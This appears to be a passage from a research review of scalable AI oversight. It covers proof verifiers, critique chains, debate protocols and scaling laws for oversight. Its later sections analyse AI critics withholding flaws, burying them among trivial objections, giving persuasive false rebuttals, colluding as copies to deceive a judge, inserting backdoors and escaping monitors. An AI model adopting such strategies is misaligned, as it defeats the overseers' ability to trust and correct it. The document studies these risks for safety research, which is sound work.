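In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure did all the labelling. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with those of experts, but they don't give a figure. With a long search that checked each candidate proof 64 times, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians, not the verifier, marked these proofs. The results show that the whole system works, but not how much the second level of checking contributes.

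### Whether the second check is easier to learn

Shao and colleagues justify the automatic procedure partly by claiming that meta-verification is easier than finding errors from scratch, and that models need fewer examples to learn it. These are two of the meanings of "easier" that matter for recursive critique. Both claims are plausible, but the paper doesn't include a comparison that tests either one.

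An earlier system for the same Olympiad used a second check without any special training. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, first released in July 2025, had a general-purpose model write and improve a solution, then prompted it separately to act as a grader. The grader writes a "bug report" that separates critical errors from gaps in the justification. The model can then review the report and delete any item that isn't a real problem. Next, it revises the solution and grades it again. The system accepts a solution only after it passes the grader five times.

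With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. In a separate evaluation, the same models earned 21% to 38% of the marks when they chose the best of 32 attempts. Huang and Yang say from experience that the grader seldom misses critical errors but sometimes objects to steps that mathematicians would consider trivial. If so, reviewing the bug report should help, because a second critic is good at removing false alarms. But Huang and Yang give no figures for the grader's accuracy and don't compare the system with and without the review.

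Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the value of checking a verifier's reasons in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*. They collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and experts marked where each invalid proof went wrong. Models then judged the proofs and explained their verdicts. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, acted as the meta-verifier and compared each explanation with the expert's annotation.

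| Model | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Rejected for the right reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections lacked an adequate explanation. A developer who scored only its verdicts would have counted these as successes. DeepSeek's meta-verifier was meant to fix this weakness in verdict-only scoring.

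The meta-verifier agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time, but it had the expert's analysis as an answer key. On its own, the same model rejected fewer than four in ten invalid proofs. It could therefore reliably compare an explanation with the right one, even though it often failed to find the errors itself. That makes it useful for training and for measuring progress, but its agreement with experts here doesn't establish how well it would judge a critique when a supervisor has no expert analysis.

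Kong and colleagues also trained two versions of a verifier. They rewarded the first for correct verdicts and the second for correct verdicts supported by good reasons. On 94 held-out proofs, the first rejected 67.3% of the invalid ones and the second 72.1%. The two versions accepted valid proofs at almost the same rate (65.5% and 66.1%). Rewarding good reasons seems to have improved the verdicts here, unlike at DeepSeek, though the gain amounts to at most about five proofs.

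Models also had trouble judging how much a flaw mattered. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 cases it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious error. A second critic that only confirmed the omission would have repeated the mistake.

### Rejecting a solution only for a confirmed error

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built OSVerify around this distinction between real errors and important ones. The method, released in October 2026, is for research problems where AI systems produce many more solutions than experts have time to read. Valid solutions are rare, so rejecting one is a serious loss. The aim is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting at most a small share of the valid ones, such as 5%.

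Suppose a share p of all solutions is valid, and the system rejects a share r of the invalid solutions and a share f of the valid ones. For every valid solution that reaches them, the experts have to read

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

solutions on average. If one solution in a hundred is valid and f is 5%, raising r from 36% to 58% cuts the reading from about 68 solutions to 45.

OSVerify uses an error proposer to list everything that might be wrong with a solution and an error validator to check each proposed error. The proposer examines the whole solution, then each half and each quarter, with the full text still available. The validator takes one proposed error at a time and classifies it 16 times as not a real error, real but minor, or substantial (serious enough to invalidate the solution). OSVerify rejects the solution if the share of "substantial" classifications for any one error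 reaches a chosen threshold.

The proposer can raise doubtful objections because the validator will remove most of them. But each objection to a valid solution increases the chance that the system wrongly rejects it. If the validator wrongly confirms 2% of false objections, and its mistakes are independent, five false objections give a valid solution almost a 10% chance of rejection. If the proposer finds no errors, the solution goes to the human experts, so the system never accepts a solution as correct just because the proposer had no objections.

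Nie and colleagues compared this with 16 votes on the whole solution. They set each method's threshold so that the method rejected at most 5% of valid solutions. The table shows the percentage of invalid solutions each method rejected.

| Problems | Model | Votes on whole solutions | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | gpt-oss-120b | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
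| | GPT-5 mini | 58.1 | 82.9 | – |
| Hard2Verify (competition proofs) | gpt-oss-120b | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| | GPT-5 mini | 82.9 | 85.7 | – |
| First Proof (research problems) | gpt-oss-120b | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |
| | GPT-5 mini | 42.6 | 60.0 | – |

OSVerify did better than voting in all six comparisons, but the tests were small. The First Proof set has only 35 valid solutions, so the 5% limit allows only one of them to be rejected. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same solutions on which they measured the results. They repeated part of the Putnam test with thresholds from 100 other valid solutions, and OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting rejected no solutions, because even a unanimous vote against a solution wasn't reliable enough to meet the target.

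OSVerify also uses more computation than 16 votes, so it is fairer to compare the two methods at equal computation. With gpt-oss-120b, increasing the votes from 16 to 64 gave no improvement on Putnam or First Proof. When both methods could use about 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per Putnam solution, voting rejected 41.4% of the invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 86.2%. This comparison somewhat favours OSVerify, because the researchers could choose its best combination of search depth and number of checks but could vary only the number of votes for voting. That advantage is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

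Having a stated flaw to check may help a language model more with accuracy than with time, because the checks still take many tokens. Based on figures that Nie and colleagues report for Hard2Verify, each search for errors produced about 1,900 tokens and each check of a proposed error about 1,400. With 16 checks per error, the validator used more than twice as many tokens as the proposer.

### Comparing 0.68 with 0.90

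Nie and colleagues offer one result as direct evidence that a proposed error is easier to judge than a whole solution. They had gpt-oss-120b judge both whole First Proof solutions and proposed errors in them, and measured its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher rejection score to a randomly chosen item that deserves rejection than to a randomly chosen item that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors.

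The two figures measure different things. The first covers 94 solutions that people had labelled valid or invalid. The second covers the errors the proposer suggested in those solutions, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which errors were substantial.

The second figure therefore doesn't count errors the proposer missed. If a solution has a subtle flaw and the proposer raises only a false objection, the validator gets credit for dismissing that objection, while a judge of the whole solution who misses the flaw loses credit. The proposer may also raise many obviously wrong objections, which would make the validator's task easier without showing much about how well it judges difficult ones.

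The labels could also affect the comparison. Random labeling mistakes by GPT-6 Astra would tend to lower the validator's score, but mistakes that both models make would raise it. Both models come from OpenAI, so they probably share some mistakes. In a better test, mathematicians would label a sample of the proposed errors. The test would also compare how accurately the model judges the same solutions with and without a proposed error.

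The main comparison avoids the problem with labels because both methods were tested on the same solutions with the same answer key. But it doesn't separate the improvement due to checking errors from the improvement due to searching more thoroughly. Nie and colleagues also added their validator to two existing verifiers, one that uses debate between several models and one that checks a proof block by block. At the 5% limit on Hard2Verify, this raised the share of invalid solutions rejected, compared with voting, from 78.8% to 84.6% for the debate verifier and from 89.6% to 94.4% for the block-by-block verifier. These verifiers already had their own ways of searching for errors, so the gains of five or six points probably better indicate what the second check adds.

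### Training the validator and using it on research papers

To train the validator, Nie and colleagues labelled every objection to a valid solution as one to dismiss. For invalid solutions, they gave the untrained validator the reference answer and any grading guidelines, had it judge each proposed error five times, and kept the error as substantial if it was judged so at least three times. The trained validator then had to reach the same verdict without the reference. This produced 1,687 examples without anyone having to rate individual critiques, a task DeepSeek had given to mathematicians.

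Training helped most on Putnam problems, which also supplied most of the training data. When the system was not allowed to reject any valid solutions, the share of invalid Putnam solutions it rejected rose from 0% to 85.8%. Before training, at least one valid solution must have scored as high as any invalid one, so no threshold could reject an invalid solution without also rejecting a valid one. The gain on First Proof was smaller, from 50.4% to 57.8% under the same rule. Training brought no gain on Hard2Verify, which Nie and colleagues attribute to the untrained validator already confirming nearly all the errors the proposer could find.

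Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify, with stronger models, to review 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. They report that it found mistakes in all 11 and that experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision. This shows that the method can find real errors in difficult work that its producers had overlooked. But they don't say how many of the objections OSVerify confirmed turned out to be wrong, so we can't tell how much of the experts' time went to false alarms.

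### Which claimed errors survive in medical notes

Critics of a mathematical proof have an unusually clear standard for what counts as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, applied a similar method to medical notes, where the standard is often less clear. They studied three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note that a clinician signs. The scribes produced 565 notes from 142 consultations. Most of the consultations were recordings, and the researchers wrote the rest.

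A model searched each note twelve times and proposed 13,678 errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to check. Two models from different companies then read the note and the transcript, and were told to refute each claimed error if they reasonably could. A third model settled disagreements. Of the claims checked, 618 (10.5%) survived, and the share varied greatly by type of error.

| Claimed error | Number checked | Confirmed (%) |
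|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2 |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6 |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7 |
| Missing information | 1,284 | 6.1 |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2 |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5 |

A checker can settle most of the claims at the top by comparing the note with the transcript. The three at the bottom require a judgment about what a note should include or how certain its wording should be. In a sample of 40 rejected claims about missing information, ten failed because the information appeared elsewhere in the note.

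But a low share doesn't show that the other claims were false. Fox and colleagues had one of the checking models review 1,295 of the claims again under a more lenient instruction, to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. For claims about text under the wrong heading, it rose from about 4% to 88.5%. The order of the types stayed roughly the same, but the differences between them became much smaller.

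Adding the second model and the tie-breaker had changed the overall share by only one percentage point, so the critics' instructions about what to count as an error mattered far more than the number of critics. The two clinicians reviewed samples of the claims without knowing the panel's verdicts. They upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected claims in their samples to be genuine errors, so their reviews don't settle which standard was right. A supervisor who used the panel's verdicts to train the scribes would teach them that many mistakes a clinician would want to correct don't matter.

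### More votes instead of a third level

All of these systems stop at the second level of critique. When their designers want a more reliable check, they repeat the second-level check. DeepSeek takes a majority of m meta-verifications, OSVerify takes 16 votes on each proposed error, and the medical study uses a panel. No third critic assesses the second critic's reasons, and the researchers don't test whether that would be easier. The results are therefore relevant to Wen and colleagues' first hypothesis but don't test the second.

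Repeating the check makes sense when it concerns one specific claim, since a third critic would save no work. Repetition helps most when the system must avoid rejecting almost any valid solutions. On First Proof, when OSVerify was allowed to reject no valid solutions, increasing the votes per error from 10 to 30 raised the share of invalid solutions it rejected from 38.7% to 56.5%. When it was allowed to reject up to 10% of valid solutions, a few votes were usually enough.

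A small audit in the medical study comes closest to a third level. A model reviewed the 40 claims about missing information that the panel had rejected, and objected to three of the rejections. A physician on the research team then reviewed ten of the 40 claims, including those three, without seeing the model's conclusions, and upheld none of its objections.

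## When critics may mislead the judge

Repeating a check helps when a critic's mistakes are random, but much less when the critic gains from a wrong verdict. This can happen if developers train critics to win the judge's approval, because a false objection that the judge believes then gets the same reward as a true one. Most work that needs oversight has no answer key to distinguish them.

Wen and colleagues recognise the related problem of reward hacking, in which a model trained against a fixed reward model can learn to exploit that reward model's mistakes. They expect recursive critique to reduce reward hacking by keeping people involved, but not to eliminate it. Their experiments can't show by how much, because the team didn't train any of the critics to win approval.

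### What a reward can and can't fix

A simple example, not taken from any of the studies, shows how a critic's incentive to raise false objections depends on the judge. Suppose a critic gains one point for every objection the judge accepts and loses c points for every one the judge rejects. If the judge accepts a share f of false objections, the critic gains an average of f − c(1 − f) points for each one it raises. The critic therefore benefits from raising false objections whenever c is less than f/(1 − f).

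If the judge accepts 30% of false objections, a penalty of half a point is enough to discourage them. If the judge accepts 80%, the penalty has to be at least four points. But if the same judge accepts only 75% of true objections, a four-point penalty means the critic loses a quarter of a point on average for each true objection, so it does better by keeping quiet about real flaws. No penalty can encourage true objections and discourage false ones unless the judge accepts the true ones more often.

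### Withheld flaws and floods of objections

Suppose the first critic of the ten-step proof detects the division by x − y but reports no flaw, perhaps because it shares a reward with the proof's author. A second critic then helps only if it searches the whole proof again, as with any no-flaw verdict.

To discourage this, a developer has to discover some of the flaws that critics withhold. One way is to plant errors, as McAleese and colleagues did when they trained CriticGPT. If 5% of the flaws a critic finds are planted and it can't tell which, the penalty for hiding a planted flaw has to be more than 19 times what the critic gains by hiding a real one. But a capable critic might learn to recognise planted errors and report only those. The developer could also reward a second critic for each confirmed flaw that the first one missed, which would give the second critic a reason to look for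 these flaws but wouldn't make them easier to find.

A critic can also mention the division but make the judge unlikely to notice it. Suppose the critic lists this objection alongside 39 accurate complaints about notation. A judge who has time to check only five of the 40, chosen at random, has a one in eight chance of checking the one about the division.

Another level of critique can help here, because a second critic can sort the list before the judge sees it. But that critic has to understand the theorem to sort the list well, and if it has the same incentive as the first, it could put the division at the bottom. It would be better to let each critic submit only one objection and to reward the critic only if that objection correctly changes the verdict on the proof. The critic would then have a reason to choose the most serious flaw. However, someone who wants to repair the proof would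 learn about only one problem at a time.

### Persuasive false rebuttals

A second critic can also attack a correct objection. For example, it might claim that step 2 rules out x = y, but the judge can check step 2 and see that it doesn't. If the critic cites an advanced theorem instead, the judge may accept the reply because it sounds expert.

Another level of critique helps if someone has both the knowledge and the incentive to answer, and if each answer narrows the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about a large software change. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input, and the code's author defends the function step by step. The reviewer then disputes one call to a software library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that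 the live system uses a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

As in the holiday debate, stopping one reply earlier would probably have changed the verdict. So the reviewer needs a reward for refuting a false rebuttal as well as for making the first objection.

Judges can't rely on how convincing a rebuttal sounds. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) reports that AI systems are now more persuasive than both groups. A judge who can look up the facts is harder to mislead than someone who only hears an argument, but loses that advantage when the facts are too difficult to check.

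### Copies that protect each other

If the author and the critics are copies of one model, they may all miss the same flaw, or all notice it and say nothing. They might not need to communicate to stay silent together, because each copy could predict what the others would do. A third critic wouldn't help if it were another copy that behaved the same way.

Some rewards would encourage this. If each critic earns a point when the next one agrees, every copy can earn its point by approving the broken proof. If the critic instead gains whatever the author loses, they no longer share that reward. But their two rewards then always add up to the same total, so copies that care only about their combined reward lose nothing by cooperating. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) warn that advanced systems might still collaborate to deceive the judge, a possibility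 they leave outside their study.

Competition can still break up such an arrangement during training, because each role is rewarded separately. Suppose the critic reports the author's hidden flaws once in every 1,000 attempts. In 100,000 attempts, it receives about 100 rewards for this, and each one makes the behaviour more likely. If it never reports them, training cannot reinforce the behaviour. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, says debate still needs "exploration guarantees", which would give developers some assurance that training tries enough of the alternatives. A critic from another developer may also be less likely to cooperate with the author, though the two could still make many of the same mistakes.

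### Opponents compared with independent critics

Unlike Wen and colleagues' protocol, debate gives one side a reason to expose the other. Suppose two responses give the answers 12 and 15 to a question whose answer is 18. A critic in recursive critique can reject both and work out 18, but a judge who has to pick one of the two as the winner will pick a wrong answer. If both responses say 18, the critic can agree, while a debate with assigned sides would force someone to argue for a wrong answer. But if both say 12, a critic has little reason to look for an error, whereas an opponent rewarded for finding one has a reason to look.

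Recursive critique therefore makes better use of honest critics who know different things, while debate is better suited to critics the supervisor doesn't trust. A developer could combine the two methods by rewarding one critic for confirmed objections while leaving the judge free to reject every answer. The judge would still have to recognise which objections are correct.

Experiments on debate have mostly used questions with known answers, but the eventual task is to give useful feedback on something like a long policy report that the supervisor doesn't understand (Michael, 2024, *Empirical Progress on Debate*). Two early studies, one with AI debaters and one with people, used questions about long passages of text, and Wen and colleagues describe the studies' results as promising. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of reasoning tasks in 2024. Wen and colleagues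 describe the benefits in that study as limited, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite all three studies as positive signs.

Engels and colleagues followed Kenton's design but compared many more models. Two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge without access to the source text chose between the answers. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. The pattern was similar on reading comprehension and logic questions, but on a set of yes-or-no questions neither judges nor debaters improved much with capability.

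The result is encouraging, but it may depend on the two debaters having similar ability, so that a more persuasive argument for the wrong answer is countered by a more persuasive argument for the right one. The judge loses this protection if the debaters cooperate or if the false side is easier to argue. Engels and colleagues mention both possibilities.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

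Even an honest opponent can lose if the flaw in the other side's argument is too hard to locate. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this problem the obfuscated argument in 2020. A dishonest debater divides an easy question into many claims that each look sound, although at least one is false and neither debater can tell which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, so a debater may not have to plan one.

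They use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast calculation called the Miller–Rabin test shows both debaters that the claim is almost certainly false, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer, and some widely used encryption depends on this difficulty.

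Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Only one of those ten claims is false, and Bob can only guess which one to challenge. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ranges, and he has to guess again. After a few rounds, he has almost certainly followed a true claim. The judge checks the last step, finds that Alice is right, and rules against Bob. Bob could win the prime-counting game because he could tell which half of the range contained the false count.

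A recursive critic has the same difficulty. It can correctly report that one of Alice's claims must be false, but the next critic can't confirm this by looking at any particular range. Further levels of critique only add guesses. In this example, the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test, but an engineering plan with 1,000 plausible steps may have no comparable test. The judge also can't reject every argument accused of containing an unlocated flaw, because a dishonest critic could make the same accusation against a sound argument.

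Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's earlier 2023 protocol avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For the software change, the author would have to explain every part of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. This removes most of the saving in work that makes debate attractive, because the debaters can no longer go straight to one disputed point.

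### Betting on where the argument is weak

Prover-estimator debate is meant to keep that saving without requiring anyone to find a hidden flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

Bob knows that one of the claims about the ten ranges is false but doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice chooses one at random and bets that 90% is too low. If the claim is true, she gains 0.1, the size of Bob's error. If it is false, she loses 0.9. She gains nine times in ten and loses once, so her average gain is zero. Betting that 90% is too high also averages zero. To profit, she has to know something about the factor's location that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

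In a full debate, Alice splits the claim she has chosen into parts, Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true, and the process repeats. The protocol compares Bob's estimates from one round to the next, and a human judge settles the last question. Bob also estimates at the start how likely Alice's main claim is to be true. An answer is drawn at random using that estimate, and Alice receives a small reward if her claim matches it. If she falsely claims that the number is prime and Bob considers this almost impossible, she receives almost nothing.

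The protocol also has to protect an honest Alice from a Bob who underestimates the probability of true claims. She can bet that his probabilities are too low, and the rewards grow in later rounds so that she can recover earlier losses. But Bob could spread his dishonesty over many steps. Suppose he gives each step of a sound ten-step proof a 90% chance of being correct and assumes that exactly one step is wrong. His estimate for each step is off by only 10 percentage points, but he gives the whole proof no chance of being valid.

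Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a correct argument to be stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. The ten-step proof has a ρ of 10, because a single bad step invalidates it. They contrast this with the claim that most published studies support a drug. If 400 of 600 studies support it, 100 of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. That is a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives a ρ of 4.

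A conclusion based on many separate pieces of evidence therefore suits the protocol better than a proof that fails if any line is wrong. But Alice only has to find one stable argument. For the software change, she could offer many tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them.

The main theorem guarantees an honest prover, Alice, a certain average reward if she has a stable argument and can correctly answer every smaller claim in it. Bob needs neither condition to keep a dishonest Alice's average reward close to what she deserves for the share of questions she answers correctly, even if her argument is obfuscated. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whose soundness it can't determine, so a supervisor loses some correct answers but avoids accepting false ones.

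Under the theorem, Bob needs only somewhat more computation than Alice, provided she makes few smaller claims in each round. The formula for his computation contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims. Each additional claim multiplies this factor by eight, and with ten claims it exceeds a billion. The reward that an honest Alice can count on also shrinks by a factor of ρ with each round. If ρ is 4, Bob's estimates must be four times as precise for each extra round, which multiplies the bound on his computation by at least 16. These are upper bounds from a proof, so a trained model might need much less.

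Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the human judge answers the last question correctly and that training finds the right strategies. In their analysis, Alice first settles on a strategy, and Bob then learns the best response to it. If Bob falls behind during training, Alice may benefit from errors he could in principle have avoided.

The theorem has changed since the first version in 2025. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one claim is true given the answers to others), and its main result was wrong. Three researchers who are now co-authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version with a definition that considers each claim's probability separately.

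In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that introduced the protocol, Barnes said she was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's views much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title a little misleading and said she was more interested in work that combined theory with experiments. Irving agreed that experiments were needed and said that those since the original work had been too weak to detect the problem. The lack of obfuscated arguments in recent debate experiments is therefore little reassurance.

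### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight becomes less reliable as the supervised system becomes more capable than its supervisor. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat the oversight, and used the results to give each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and a player 400 points behind has about a 9% chance of winning. They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models.

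| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden opponent | Overseers improve faster | 13.5 |
| Debate | A judge chooses the correct side | Mainly overseers improve | 51.7 |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor detects hidden behaviour in a program | Opponents improve faster | 10.0 |
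| Wargames | A monitor prevents a simulated AI from escaping | Mainly overseers improve | 9.4 |

Debate seems far safer than the other games, but the 51.7% estimate is less than two points better than a judge would do by guessing at random. It supports the view that debate stops a strong opponent from making a weak judge do worse than chance, but not that the judge could provide a useful training signal when the gap between them is so large.

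The games also differ in why the opponents succeed. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at inserting hidden behaviour without breaking the program. They were no better at hiding a working backdoor from the auditor, so better deception doesn't explain their greater success.

The estimates in the table already allow for nesting, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues calculate the chance that all the steps succeed. In the simplest version of their model, an extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Let Δ be the general gap between the first overseer and the final system, n the number of steps, and L the overseer's rating advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. The chance of success is

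[1 + 10^((Δ/n − L)/400)]⁻ⁿ.

Smaller steps make each game easier to win, but the overseers have to win more of them. For a general gap of 500 points, the formula gives these results.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step (%) | Two steps (%) | Three steps (%) | Four steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 points | 50.0 | 65.3 | 66.3 | 64.6 |
| 200 points | 15.1 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 13.5 |
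| −100 points | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Nesting helps if, between equally able models, overseeing is easier than evading oversight, but adding steps eventually reduces the benefit. If evading is easier, every extra step makes success less likely. These results apply only indirectly to recursive critique, because a critique chain adds judgments of the same response, whereas nesting produces a new trusted model at each step. A later critic can correct an earlier critic's mistake, but Engels and colleagues count nesting as a success only if every step succeeds.

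The researchers tested single steps and calculated the nested results by assuming that the steps are independent. That assumption could be wrong, because a deceptive model that the first overseer trusts could make the next step fail too. The researchers also told models to act as opponents instead of training them to deceive, and they warn that the games are simpler than real oversight. The figures are more useful for showing what makes nesting work than for predicting how often it will fail in practice.

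### Whether people can rely on a weaker judge

In August 2026, Irving and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. In *Transcript*, edited by gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky said he expects superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

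Irving's work with Brown-Cohen offers one reason for optimism, because a weaker judge only has to answer the last small question correctly and the protocol rejects arguments that are too fragile to assess. A sceptic can reply that these guarantees assume ideal play, which training may not produce. Institutions also have to accept the rejections, and a developer has a commercial reason to relax the rules if the protocol keeps rejecting correct but unstable answers.

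*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* covers only low-stakes uses, not superalignment in general. Even with good human input, enough exploration and a solution to obfuscated arguments, it relies on continued training to correct the system's remaining faults. Judging one of many routine programs may be low-stakes, because developers can find a wrong verdict later and train against it, but a wrong verdict on releasing a new gene into an ecosystem could do permanent damage.
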